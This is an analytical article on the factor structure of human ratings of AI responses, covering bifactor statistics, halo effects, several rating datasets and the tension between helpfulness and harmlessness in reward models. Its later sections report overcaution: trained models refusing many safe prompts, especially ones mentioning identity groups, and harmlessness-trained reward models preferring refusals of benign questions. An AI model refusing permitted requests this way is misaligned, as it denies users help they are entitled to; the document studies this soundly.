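Few sets of ratings are strictly one-dimensional, so researchers often use the bifactor model to help judge whether a single total is still usable. In this model, every rating depends on a general factor and on a specific factor that it shares with a few similar ratings. The factors are uncorrelated. If we assume that the two pairs depend equally on the general factor, each rating has a loading of 0.63 on that factor, which accounts for the correlation of 0.4 between the pairs. Each rating also has a loading of 0.55 on its specific factor, which adds 0.3 to the correlation within each pair.

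Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variation that the factors explain. We divide the sum of the squared general loadings by the sum of all the squared loadings, general and specific. For the two pairs, this gives 1.6/2.8, or 57%.

Omega hierarchical is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor. To calculate it, we square the sum of the general loadings and divide by the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix. For the two pairs, this gives 6.4/10, or 0.64. The matrix in which every correlation was 0.5 has an omega hierarchical of 0.80. Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of a scale's reliability, is 0.80 for both matrices, because in its standardised form it depends only on the number of ratings and their average correlation.

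The difference can be large. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* reports an alpha of 0.85 for a questionnaire about observing movements, but an omega hierarchical of 0.55 and an explained common variance of 44%. By contrast, *The preliminary measurement properties of the person-centred community care inventory (PERCCI)* reports an omega hierarchical of 0.88 and an explained common variance of 76% for a scale with three subscales. A total score loses much less information for the second scale, although a strict test might reject a single factor for both.

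Reise and colleagues examined what goes wrong when researchers ignore the specific factors. They constructed 120 sets of correlations from bifactor models, analysed each as if it had one factor, and estimated how strongly that factor was related to an outcome. The true value was always 0.50. In one case, with 36 ratings in 12 groups of three, the general factor accounted for only 20% of the common variance and the one-factor model fit badly (CFI = 0.37), but the estimate was 0.45, fairly close to the true value. In another case, with three groups of 12, the fit was acceptable by both RMSEA and SRMR, but the estimate was only 0.40.

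The number of groups matters because a specific factor affects only the correlations within its own group. Correlations between ratings from different groups reflect the general factor alone. They make up 94% of all correlations with 12 groups of three ratings, but only 69% with three groups of 12. When the share is below 80%, Reise and colleagues tentatively suggest that explained common variance should be above 60% and omega hierarchical above 0.70. The two-pair example, where the share is 67%, narrowly misses both benchmarks. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses stricter rules of thumb, 70% and 0.80.

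A good fit for a bifactor model is weak evidence that a general factor exists, because simulations in several areas of psychology have found that fit indices favour the bifactor model (Greene, *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*). A strong general factor could arise because responses that are good in one way tend to be good in others, or because raters let an overall impression influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Both could produce the same correlations.

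### When people compare instead of rating

In many AI datasets, people say which of two responses is better on each attribute, or that the two are tied. Ordinary correlations between these answers, coded as 1, 0 and −1, would be too low because the answers don't record how much better one response is. A polychoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each answer reflects a continuous judgment that follows a bell curve, and that the person answers "A" when the judgment is above one threshold, "B" when it is below another, and "tie" in between. We estimate the thresholds and the correlation between the underlying judgments from how often each combination of answers occurs.

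The correction can be large. If there are no ties and A and B win equally often, an underlying correlation of 0.7 appears as an ordinary correlation of 0.49, and one of 0.4 appears as 0.26. In the two-pair example, coarser answers alone would lower the first eigenvalue's share from 62.5% to about 50%.

Comparisons also remove some rater biases. If a generous rater adds a point to every score, the extra point cancels out when two responses are compared. Halo effects remain, because a rater who prefers one response overall may then favour it on every attribute.

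Another format asks raters to choose between attributes, such as whether "useful" or "safe" describes a response better. Traditional scoring gives a point to each attribute the rater chooses, so every response gets the same total and none can score high on everything. If three attributes have equally variable scores, the correlations between them must average −0.5, even if useful responses are usually also safe. A factor analysis of these scores would be almost meaningless.

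Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, addressed this problem for personality questionnaires, in which people choose the statement that describes them best. Their Thurstonian item response model uses the idea behind Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. Each statement has some appeal to a person, which the model writes as

appeal = μ + λ × η + ε

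Here μ is the statement's average appeal, η is the person's level of the trait the statement measures, λ is the statement's loading on that trait, and ε is random variation. The person picks the statement with the greater appeal. By fitting this model to many choices, researchers can estimate each trait separately, without forcing the correlations between traits to be negative.

We could apply the model to AI by putting the response in the person's place and letting η stand for the response's level of an attribute. This would still be a poor way to look for a general factor. If every statement loaded equally on that factor, the factor would add the same amount to the appeal of both statements in a choice and cancel out. Raters would then make the same choices about a response that is good at everything as about one that is bad at everything.

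### The choice of attributes, prompts and responses

All these methods describe only the ratings that researchers collected. If nobody rates honesty, no honesty factor can appear. If raters judge both "accurate" and "factually correct", the two will correlate so closely that they may look like a separate factor. Cattell called such factors "bloated specifics". Braeken and van Assen follow the common advice that a usable factor needs at least three ratings.

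The prompts matter for a similar reason. If everyone asks for recipes and limericks, nearly all the responses will be harmless, so harmlessness ratings will vary mainly by chance. They won't correlate with other ratings, even if people care a great deal about harmlessness when a prompt is dangerous.

The choice of responses can create a general factor. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated among the responses of any one model, but a strong model is two standard deviations better than a weak one on both. In a pool with equal numbers of responses from each model, the two attributes correlate at 0.5. Pooling generous and harsh raters has the same effect on numerical ratings. Strauss and Preacher warn that ignoring groups like these in an analysis can make data appear to have a bifactor structure.

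Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. These were test scores, not human ratings, but if raters notice such differences between models, responses from a wide range of models could show a general factor that is much weaker among the responses of a single model. Researchers can check for this by subtracting each model's average ratings from the ratings of its responses before computing the correlations. In the example with a strong and a weak model, the correlation of 0.5 would drop to zero.

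## How many factors appear when people rate AI responses?

When people rate AI responses on many attributes, one factor usually accounts for most of what the ratings have in common, though smaller differences between attributes remain. The large factor might reflect real differences in quality or a halo effect.

### Thirty ratings of a conversation

One detailed factor analysis comes from HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Before the main study, Petrova and colleagues ran a pilot with 514 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person used a different language model for each of six everyday tasks, such as planning a week of meals or following up on a job application. They rated the experience on 30 scales. Seven covered broad qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, 21 covered narrower qualities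 within those seven, and the other two covered the model's speed and whether the person would use it again.

Four eigenvalues were above 1. Counting eigenvalues above 1 suggests four factors, but psychometricians trust this rule least. Petrova and colleagues then fitted models with three, four and five factors. The three- and five-factor models gave impossible results, with the factors explaining more than 100% of the variance of at least one rating. Extracting too many factors can cause this, but if three were too many, four would be too, and the four-factor model didn't have this problem. A few problematic ratings are a more likely cause. If so, the failures are weak evidence about the right number of factors. A comparison with random data would have been a better guide, but Petrova and colleagues don't report one.

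They also tested a model they had drawn up in advance, with factors for task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. Some of the estimated correlations between these factors were above 1, including the one between task effectiveness and reasoning (1.006).

An estimated correlation between factors can exceed 1, although a true correlation can't, because the statistical model infers it from the ratings. When all the loadings are equal, the estimate is the correlation between ratings from different groups divided by the correlation between ratings in the same group. If those correlations are 0.805 and 0.800, the estimate is 0.805/0.800, or 1.006. This means that ratings of reasoning predict ratings of task effectiveness as well as the task ratings predict one another. The estimate can land slightly above 1 when the true value is just below it, either because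 of sampling error or because the model omits a link between particular ratings. In either case, people in the pilot barely distinguished how well an AI reasoned from how well it did the task.

Petrova and colleagues settled on four groups containing 28 of the 30 ratings. They report Cronbach's alpha for each group, from which we can work out roughly how closely its ratings correlate:

| Group | Ratings | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
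|---|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 | 0.58 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 | 0.61 |

High alphas show that the ratings in each group are correlated with each other, but not that the groups are separate. If all 28 ratings had an average correlation of only 0.6, the alpha for the whole set would be 0.98, higher than for any of the four groups. Petrova and colleagues concluded that task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness formed one closely related construct, and they kept adaptiveness separate partly to preserve a useful distinction. Trust and safety was the most distinct group, although it too was correlated with general performance.

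The pilot may also overstate how much the attributes have in common, because it probably mixed generous raters with harsh ones and strong models with weak ones.

### Five answers about each pair

The main study, reported in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026), covers 51 models and about 23,700 people. Participants talk to two anonymous models at once, then say which was better, or that they tied, on each of the four dimensions and overall. Using comparisons removes the effect of some raters being more generous or harsher than others. A single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five answers, and its loadings differ by less than 0.04 between demographic groups.

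Depending on how Prolific calculated it, the 65% implies that two answers about the same pair correlate at about 0.56 or 0.65 on average. One of the five answers is the overall winner, which people presumably choose based on the same qualities as the other four, so including it makes the common factor look stronger. Limiting each answer to three options makes the factor look weaker.

Prolific also sorted 48,864 votes with a clear overall winner by how the other four answers lined up with it:

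| Family | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | No dimension goes against the winner, and at most one is a tie |
| Focus | 41% | Some dimensions favour the winner and the others are ties |
| Flip | 17% | At least one dimension favours the loser |

In about 8,300 votes, then, someone picked a winner but also said the other model was better in some way. These flips aren't strong evidence against a single dimension, because one factor can produce them too if each answer also contains some random error. Suppose all five answers depend on one factor plus independent noise, and people choose "tie" about as often as they do in HUMAINE. Roughly 16% of votes will contain a flip if the answers correlate at about 0.65, and about a quarter will if they correlate at 0.56. The observed rate of 17% falls within this range.

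People's feelings about the winner also don't show whether flips are trade-offs or noise. On a five-point scale of how likely they were to use the winner again, people averaged 4.52 after a sweep, 4.40 after a focus vote and 4.27 after a flip. Prolific describes flips as conscious trade-offs, which could explain the lower average after a flip. But noise could also explain it, because noise would cause most of its flips when the two models were close, and people are likely to be less enthusiastic about a narrow winner.

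The content of the flips is better evidence. The trust answer goes against the overall pick especially often in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. Noise alone would not explain this unless those conversations had more close calls. Prolific also divided the three families into finer patterns and found that someone who had produced a pattern once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again, even with other models and topics. Some of this repetition may come from a habit of choosing "tie", because the patterns depend partly on which answers are ties.

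### Does the common factor explain the 66% limit?

Prolific also used the text of the conversation to predict which model a person would pick. Predictors that used features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model, were right about 66% of the time. Predictors that used only sentence embeddings, which represent what a text is about as a list of numbers, were right about 59% of the time.

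Several attempts to improve the predictions failed. Asking a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner changed accuracy by about one point, even when it saw the rater's past reasoning. Sorting people into hidden classes with different preferences gave no improvement. Prolific then told a language model which conversations had won, had it explain the choices, and turned its explanations into new features. It scored the conversations again on these features without revealing the winners. The new features made the predictions 1.4 points worse, so the explanations had been rationalisations.

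Prolific calls the match between the 65% and the 66% "probably not a coincidence." It argues that if most of a rating is one overall judgment, a predictor can at best recover that judgment, so the judgment's share of the variance limits the predictor's accuracy.

The two percentages measure different things, however. A factor that explains 65% of the variance in someone's underlying preference has a correlation of √0.65, or 0.81, with it. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, they point in the same direction with probability

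1/2 + arcsin(0.81)/π ≈ 0.80

Someone who knew the factor exactly would therefore predict about 80% of the picks correctly. A predictor that is right 66% of the time has a correlation of about 0.48 with the underlying preference, so it explains only about 23% of the variance in that preference.

A more basic problem is that the 65% measures how well one person's five answers agree with one another, while the 66% measures how well the conversation predicts one of those answers. If each rater tossed a coin once and used the result to answer all five questions, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but no predictor could beat 50%.

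Accuracy is similarly limited in data from a different questionnaire. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly with a simple model and about 67% with a more flexible one. Anthropic's early reward model ordered 67% to 74% correctly. Much of the error probably comes from pairs that are close in quality. In HUMAINE, the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large when there was a clear winner, and those pairs were easy to predict.

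We don't know how much of the remaining error is noise in people's choices. If noise alone limited prediction accuracy to 66%, people who judged the same pair twice would pick the same winner 55% to 66% of the time, depending on how much the pairs differed in difficulty. Prolific plans to repeat pairs this way but had not done so when the report came out.

### Which attributes go with helpfulness?

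Two datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA show more directly which qualities go together. For the first, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 people rate some 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One language model wrote all the responses, so differences between models cannot have created the correlations. For the second, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used responses from a wider range of models and had at least three people rate each one. These are the correlations with helpfulness:

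| Attribute | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first dataset, the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, but it predicts little that correctness doesn't already predict. In the second dataset, correctness alone explains 89% of the variance.

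The correlations mainly reflect how closely a rating of overall quality follows whether the response is right and complete. They don't mean that two independent attributes turned out to be the same. The instructions to raters described helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and counted missing information as a failure of correctness. Under those definitions, a response that is accurate and does everything the user asked for can hardly be unhelpful.

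Several things changed between the two datasets, so the rise from 0.85 to 0.94 has more than one possible cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness mattered more once nearly all responses were coherent. The average coherence score had risen to 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation to correlate with anything. But averaging several raters' scores also removes noise, which strengthens correlations. The researchers and the company that collected the ratings also discarded about half the annotations, many because raters disagreed.

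Unlike a high score for correctness, a high score for verbosity or complexity isn't always good. In a factor analysis, these two scales could easily produce a second factor, because people can see how long a response is whether or not they like it. That factor would be a dimension of the responses but not of approval. Length could still affect approval even if the correlation between them is close to zero, since this could happen if people prefer medium-length responses to very short or very long ones.

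The same contrast appears in Open Assistant, an earlier dataset made by volunteers, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison. In that dataset, creativity correlates with overall quality at 0.34 and humour at −0.10. None of these datasets includes a harmlessness scale that we could compare with the others. HelpSteer2's raters only marked each response as a pass or fail for safety.

NVIDIA's newer dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), draws on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, but it cannot update the figures because it collects overall preferences, not a score for each attribute. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) does collect separate ratings, for 776 spoken conversations with seven audio models. Response quality and task effectiveness correlate with overall satisfaction at 0.77 and 0.78, while how natural the model sounded is much more weakly related to the other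 ratings. As in HUMAINE and HelpSteer, judgments about whether the model did the job correlate more strongly with each other than with judgments about its manner.

### Good models and good responses

The audio study also shows how averaging can make attributes look more alike. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings and compared the seven models, every pair of attributes correlated above 0.94. Across individual conversations, even the attributes most closely related to satisfaction correlated with it at only about 0.78. Seven models are too few for precise correlations, but we would expect averaging to raise them, because it removes whatever was peculiar to one conversation or listener and leaves the general differences between strong and weak models.

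Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 with 1,396 participants. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored every answer. Afterwards, they rated their favourite answer on seven attributes: values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues averaged these attribute ratings for each of 21 models. Across models, the mean correlation between pairs of attributes was 0.92, so if people rated a model as more factual, they usually also rated it as safer and more creative.

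The average of all seven, which Chen and colleagues call common perceived quality, was fairly stable. When they split the raters into two random halves, the models' scores from the two halves correlated at 0.69. One person's mood or generosity can't produce that agreement, although a bias that most people share could.

If common quality were the only factor, people's scores would not depend on which attributes they cared about. Chen and colleagues tested this by matching people's stated priorities with the models' strengths as other participants saw them. People who gave an attribute a higher priority gave higher scores to models that others saw as strong in it. For each standard deviation of extra priority, the weight on the matching strength rose by 0.93 points on average. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the effect averaged −0.06. When they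 kept the right pairs but removed common perceived quality, the effect fell from 0.93 to 0.29, still clearly above zero.

The models had different strengths that mattered to different people, but the effects were small. They were less than one point, whereas a participant's scores for the answers to one message typically spanned 52 points. The attribute ratings are also limited because participants gave them only to the answer they liked best. A model's safety ratings, for example, leave out the answers that participants liked less.

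### Real quality or a halo?

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers who thought highly of a man's intelligence tended to rate his physique, leadership and character highly as well. He thought the correlations were too high to reflect the men's actual qualities, and blamed a "halo" effect in which an officer's general opinion of a man influenced each separate rating.

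Correlations alone could not prove the halo effect, since fit men might also have been better leaders. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested it experimentally in 1977. They showed each student one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although he had the same face and accent in both. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) takes its definition of the halo effect from their work. It also notes a looser definition from 1981, which counts any correlation between two independent attributes as a halo.

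Prolific interprets HUMAINE's common factor as a halo effect, with the four dimensions being "partly redundant" versions of one overall judgment. That may be right, but the 65% figure could also arise if some models were better than others at everything.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides more direct evidence about AI responses. As an attention check, people were sometimes shown a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. This swap should lower ratings of relevance but not of factual accuracy, because the facts in the response are unchanged and the instructions were to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Yet people reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped responses. They did not report more repetition or refusals, which are easier to check. This suggests that a bad impression affects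 the judgments that take the most effort.

Length may have a similar influence. In PRISM, people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative and gave them higher scores overall. Chen and colleagues found that, after controlling for other features of the text, length predicted perceived factuality better than a count of numbers and names designed to measure how informative an answer was. This is weaker evidence of a halo than it first appears, because PRISM's question combined "factual and informative", and a longer answer often does contain more information. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were also more accurate.

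In HelpSteer2, after the filtering, two people's ratings of the same response agreed at 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average of three such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.92. If people's errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages could not correlate at more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94, so people who rate a response too highly for correctness must also tend to rate it too highly for helpfulness.

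A halo effect would do this, but so would an honest mistake. A rater who misses a factual error in a response will overrate both its correctness and its helpfulness, and has good reason to let the first judgment affect the second.

### What happens when judges see one question at a time?

If answering several questions together encourages a halo, asking them separately should weaken it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this with AI judges that scored Brazilian school essays on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so correlations between the raw scores are not evidence of a halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that accounts for essay quality, skill difficulty and judge severity, and measured how strongly the unexplained parts of the five scores were correlated.

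When six of the cheaper models gave all five scores in one reply, the median leftover correlation was 0.31. When they gave each score in a separate reply, the median fell to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. The essays were the same both times, so the difference must come from how the models produced their scores. The remaining 0.16 could be a halo effect that persists even when the models give one score at a time, or real links between skills that the analysis failed to remove.

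Sunkavalli planned this test after seeing the main results, and it involved no human raters. Trained people who scored two sets of English essays showed the same kind of leftover correlation, ranging from 0.36 to 0.59, at least as high as for most of the AI judges. But such correlations depend heavily on the statistical model. When Sunkavalli analysed the same human scores without the AI judges, the correlations were between 0 and 0.26. A drop from 0.31 to 0.16 within one experiment is therefore more informative than any single value.

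### Separating the two in people

The simplest design for human raters is to compare different people's ratings of different attributes. Suppose one person's ratings of accuracy and harmlessness correlate at 0.6, but one person's accuracy ratings and another person's harmlessness ratings correlate at only 0.3. The 0.3 correlation must come from the responses or from reactions that most raters share, because the two sets of ratings come from different people. The other half of the 0.6 comes from the individual rater, for example through a halo effect.

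Different people also disagree about the same attribute, so the lower correlation would not by itself show that accuracy and harmlessness are separate. To correct for this disagreement, we divide the lower correlation by the correlation between two people's ratings of the same attribute. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, we estimate that the shared perceptions of accuracy and harmlessness correlate at 0.6, which is well below 1, so there would be two dimensions. If one person's accuracy ratings and another's harmlessness ratings had correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the estimate would be 1, and one dimension would be enough.

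A dataset called MultiPref already allows this calculation. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses, and each person said which response was more helpful, which was more truthful, which was more harmless and which was better overall. In a related analysis of the data, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares one person's overall choice with that person's own judgments of the three attributes, then with the average judgments of the other three people.

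MultiPref had every rater answer every question, which is a weakness for this purpose. If most people dislike a response because it is untruthful, and therefore also rate it as less harmless, the correlation between different raters will rise too. A better design would give each group of raters only one question. Hosking and colleagues partly did this by having one group rate overall quality and another mark errors, but the second group still looked for all ten kinds of error together.

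Even separate groups of raters can share a bias. If everyone is impressed by length, long responses will get higher ratings for accuracy from one group and for helpfulness from another. To rule this out, researchers would have to control the responses as well as the questions. They could write four versions of each response: one unchanged, one with a factual error, one with an insult, and one with both. Separate groups would then rate either accuracy or harmlessness. If a factual error that could hurt nobody still lowers the harmlessness ratings, there is a halo effect. Errors and insults are unrelated across the four versions, so they can't make the two sets of ratings correlate unless errors affect the harmlessness ratings or insults affect the accuracy ratings.

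## Do helpfulness and harmlessness lie on one scale?

Helpfulness and harmlessness usually conflict when someone asks for help with a robbery, but rarely when someone asks for a recipe. A response's helpfulness is therefore a poor predictor of its harmlessness unless we also know the request. A single score can still predict many of the choices people make, but only if it depends on the request as well as the response.

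### Training on one attribute and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues collected people's choices about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they could test whether one kind predicts the other. They trained reward models on 42,000 choices each, varying the share about helpfulness from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and tested each model on new choices of both kinds. Models trained on only one kind did "significantly worse than chance" on the other.

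If helpfulness were unrelated to harmlessness, a model trained to pick the more helpful response would pick the less harmful one about half the time. If it does so much less than half the time, its helpfulness scores are negatively correlated with harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues show these results as curves, but *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, gives exact figures for a similar case. Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, an outside reward model built to predict which response people will find more helpful. It was right about 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness choices but only 34.2% of its harmlessness choices. Reversing all its harmlessness picks would have made it right 65.8% of the time, so the response it rated less helpful was usually the one labelled more harmless.

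The results in the other direction are less consistent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes a reward model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness choices. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, which is about chance rather than below it.

Whether helpfulness and harmlessness lie on one scale seems to depend on which pairs of answers are tested. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data. In two test sets where a strong language model's answer should have beaten a weaker one's, the models trained on harmlessness picked the right answer only 16% to 18% of the time. But they scored 64% to 74% on four sets of trick pairs, in which the worse answer looks helpful. They may have learned to mark down impressive-looking answers, whether or not those answers are better.

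The models differed most when one response refused and the other complied:

| Test pairs | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (refusing is right) | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests (refusing is right) | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous (answering is right) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The models trained on helpfulness almost never preferred refusals of dangerous requests, while those trained on harmlessness preferred refusals even for safe questions that contained an alarming word.

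All these experiments share a weakness because Anthropic's two sets of choices differ in their prompts as well as in the question the workers answered. When a model is trained on the helpfulness choices, its training data contain few hostile requests, so its harmlessness score partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar prompts. We also can't calculate the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness from these data, because the workers answered only one question about each pair.

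### What the "harmless" labels contain

Anthropic's labels may also exaggerate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other was labelled harmless even if it was also quite harmful, or useless.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of these "harmless" responses and sorted them into three groups:

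| Group | Share | What the responses did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained what was wrong with the request |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produced nonsense, repeated the question, or failed to understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Gave harmful content, but less than the alternative |

Only one person labelled each response, and the labellers were the researchers themselves. Even so, a second reader would have to disagree with their labels very often to raise the 11.8% to a majority.

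A reward model trained on these choices will learn to favour failed answers, even if nobody values a failed answer for its own sake. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the data. After training on the helpfulness choices alone, the models refused almost nothing. After training on both sets, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals they counted probably reflected confusion rather than caution.

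Some refusals had little to do with harm. One model refused 92% of safe questions when they mentioned African Americans, but 20% when the same questions mentioned older people. Some terms for ethnic and religious groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, which may have led the model to associate them with harm. When the researchers removed every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models, two of the three refused fewer safe prompts.

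Chehbouni and colleagues argue that other researchers have been too quick to treat the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as inevitable, when some of it comes from poor data. Bai and colleagues had partly conceded this. They had asked raters to pick the more harmful response, so their data showed what models should avoid but rarely included good replies to hostile requests. A good reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to dissuade the person.

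Poor labels could explain part of SteamSHP-XL's 34.2%, because many of the "harmless" responses in that test set were failures to answer. But part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is real, because poor labels can't explain the 0.2% in Tanwar and Atanasova's results. Those models had learned only from helpfulness choices and were tested on pairs from a different dataset, in which the right response was to refuse a dangerous request.

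### Asking both questions about the same pair

Two related projects at Peking University asked people to judge both the helpfulness and the harmlessness of the same responses. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used hostile prompts, most of them from Anthropic, and had a small language model write several responses to each. Workers first checked every response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it fell into none of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

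The instructions treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate attributes, so clear, complete directions for making methamphetamine counted as both helpful and extremely harmful. This makes the two more likely to conflict than if the definition of helpfulness excluded responses that endanger the user. How distinct the attributes are depends partly on how researchers define them.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used the same method, and then had workers give a single overall preference for responses from the first round of the project. This let them compare how often workers agreed with one another:

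| Study | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | One overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 69.00% | 66.53% | 61.65% |
| Ji and colleagues | 62.39% | 60.91% | not asked |

The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of these when workers had judged the attributes separately, but fewer than 80% when workers had given one overall preference.

One explanation is that raters see the same qualities but weigh them differently, as Ruth and Omar do in the sedative example. If many raters do this, a single overall question will produce more disagreement than separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness.

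However, agreement can also fall when all raters weight helpfulness and harmlessness the same way. Suppose response A is one point more helpful than B, and B is one point more harmless than A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater asked about either attribute alone will pick the better response 73% of the time, so two raters will agree 61% of the time. If both are instead asked for an overall choice and weight the attributes equally, the two differences cancel out, each rater chooses at random, and they agree only 50% of the time. Hostile prompts probably produce many such pairs.

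The separate questions had another advantage. In the BeaverTails procedure, workers always had to rank a response marked safe above one marked unsafe. Two workers who saw the same safety labels therefore had to agree about any pair with one safe and one unsafe response, even if they might have disagreed without the rule.

The figures from Ji and colleagues are another reason for caution. They asked the two questions separately and got agreement of only 62.39% and 60.91%, close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues got from a single question. On the same separate questions, the two projects differ by about six points, roughly as large as the effect that Dai and colleagues attribute to separating the questions.

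A better test would ask the same people all three questions about the same pairs of responses. If people disagree because they weight the two attributes differently, they should disagree most when one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, and each person should tend to favor the same attribute across pairs. If they disagree because the attributes cancel out, they should still disagree most about those pairs, but nobody should consistently favor one attribute.

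### How the mix of prompts changes the correlation

The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on which prompts we include, so even perfect labels would not give us a single value for it. Suppose we have 900 pairs of responses to ordinary requests and 100 pairs of responses to hostile ones. The more helpful response is also the more harmless one in 80% of the ordinary pairs, but in only 20% of the hostile pairs. The two labels then favour the same response in 720 + 20 = 740 of the 1,000 pairs, or 74%.

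Anyone who saw only the 74% might conclude that the two attributes largely measure the same thing, with some noise. But they conflict in four out of five hostile pairs, where harmlessness matters most. Changing the mix of prompts changes the conclusion, even though people judge each kind of request exactly as before:

| Share of hostile requests | Labels favour the same response | Correlation between labels |
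|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 26% | −0.48 |
| 100% | 20% | −0.60 |

(The correlations assume that we code each label as +1 or −1, depending on which response it favours, and that each response in a pair is equally likely to win.)

Helpfulness and harmlessness don't lie on one scale, because the relationship between them changes from one request to another. When half the prompts are hostile, the two look unrelated overall, although they are strongly related within each half. A negative correlation alone wouldn't rule out a single scale, since if the more helpful response were always the more harmful one, the two would be opposite ends of the same scale.

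This helps reconcile the cross-tests with the large general factor in HUMAINE. Most of HUMAINE's conversations were probably closer to the 900 ordinary pairs, and a small number of hostile ones would barely change the overall correlations. In BeaverTails, by contrast, nearly all the prompts came from attempts to provoke harmful responses. We can't infer from either dataset how the attributes are related in general. Researchers need to report the correlation separately for each kind of prompt, or at least say how many prompts were hostile.

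### One score that depends on the prompt

A reward model also reads the prompt, so it could learn when each attribute matters. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness choices learned both attributes. They suggest that such a model may in effect identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly.

Bai and colleagues also found that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller in larger models. When they gave harmlessness choices ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for their largest, with 52 billion.

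Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar trend in one family of models. With 135 million parameters, a model trained on both sets was about six points less accurate than models trained on one set and tested on the same kind of choice. With 1.7 billion, the gap was about one point. A second, older family showed no such trend. The combined models did poorly on clear-cut cases, such as the dangerous requests in the table above, where they preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time. All these models are tiny by current standards, so they are a poor guide to how well a large reward model could do.

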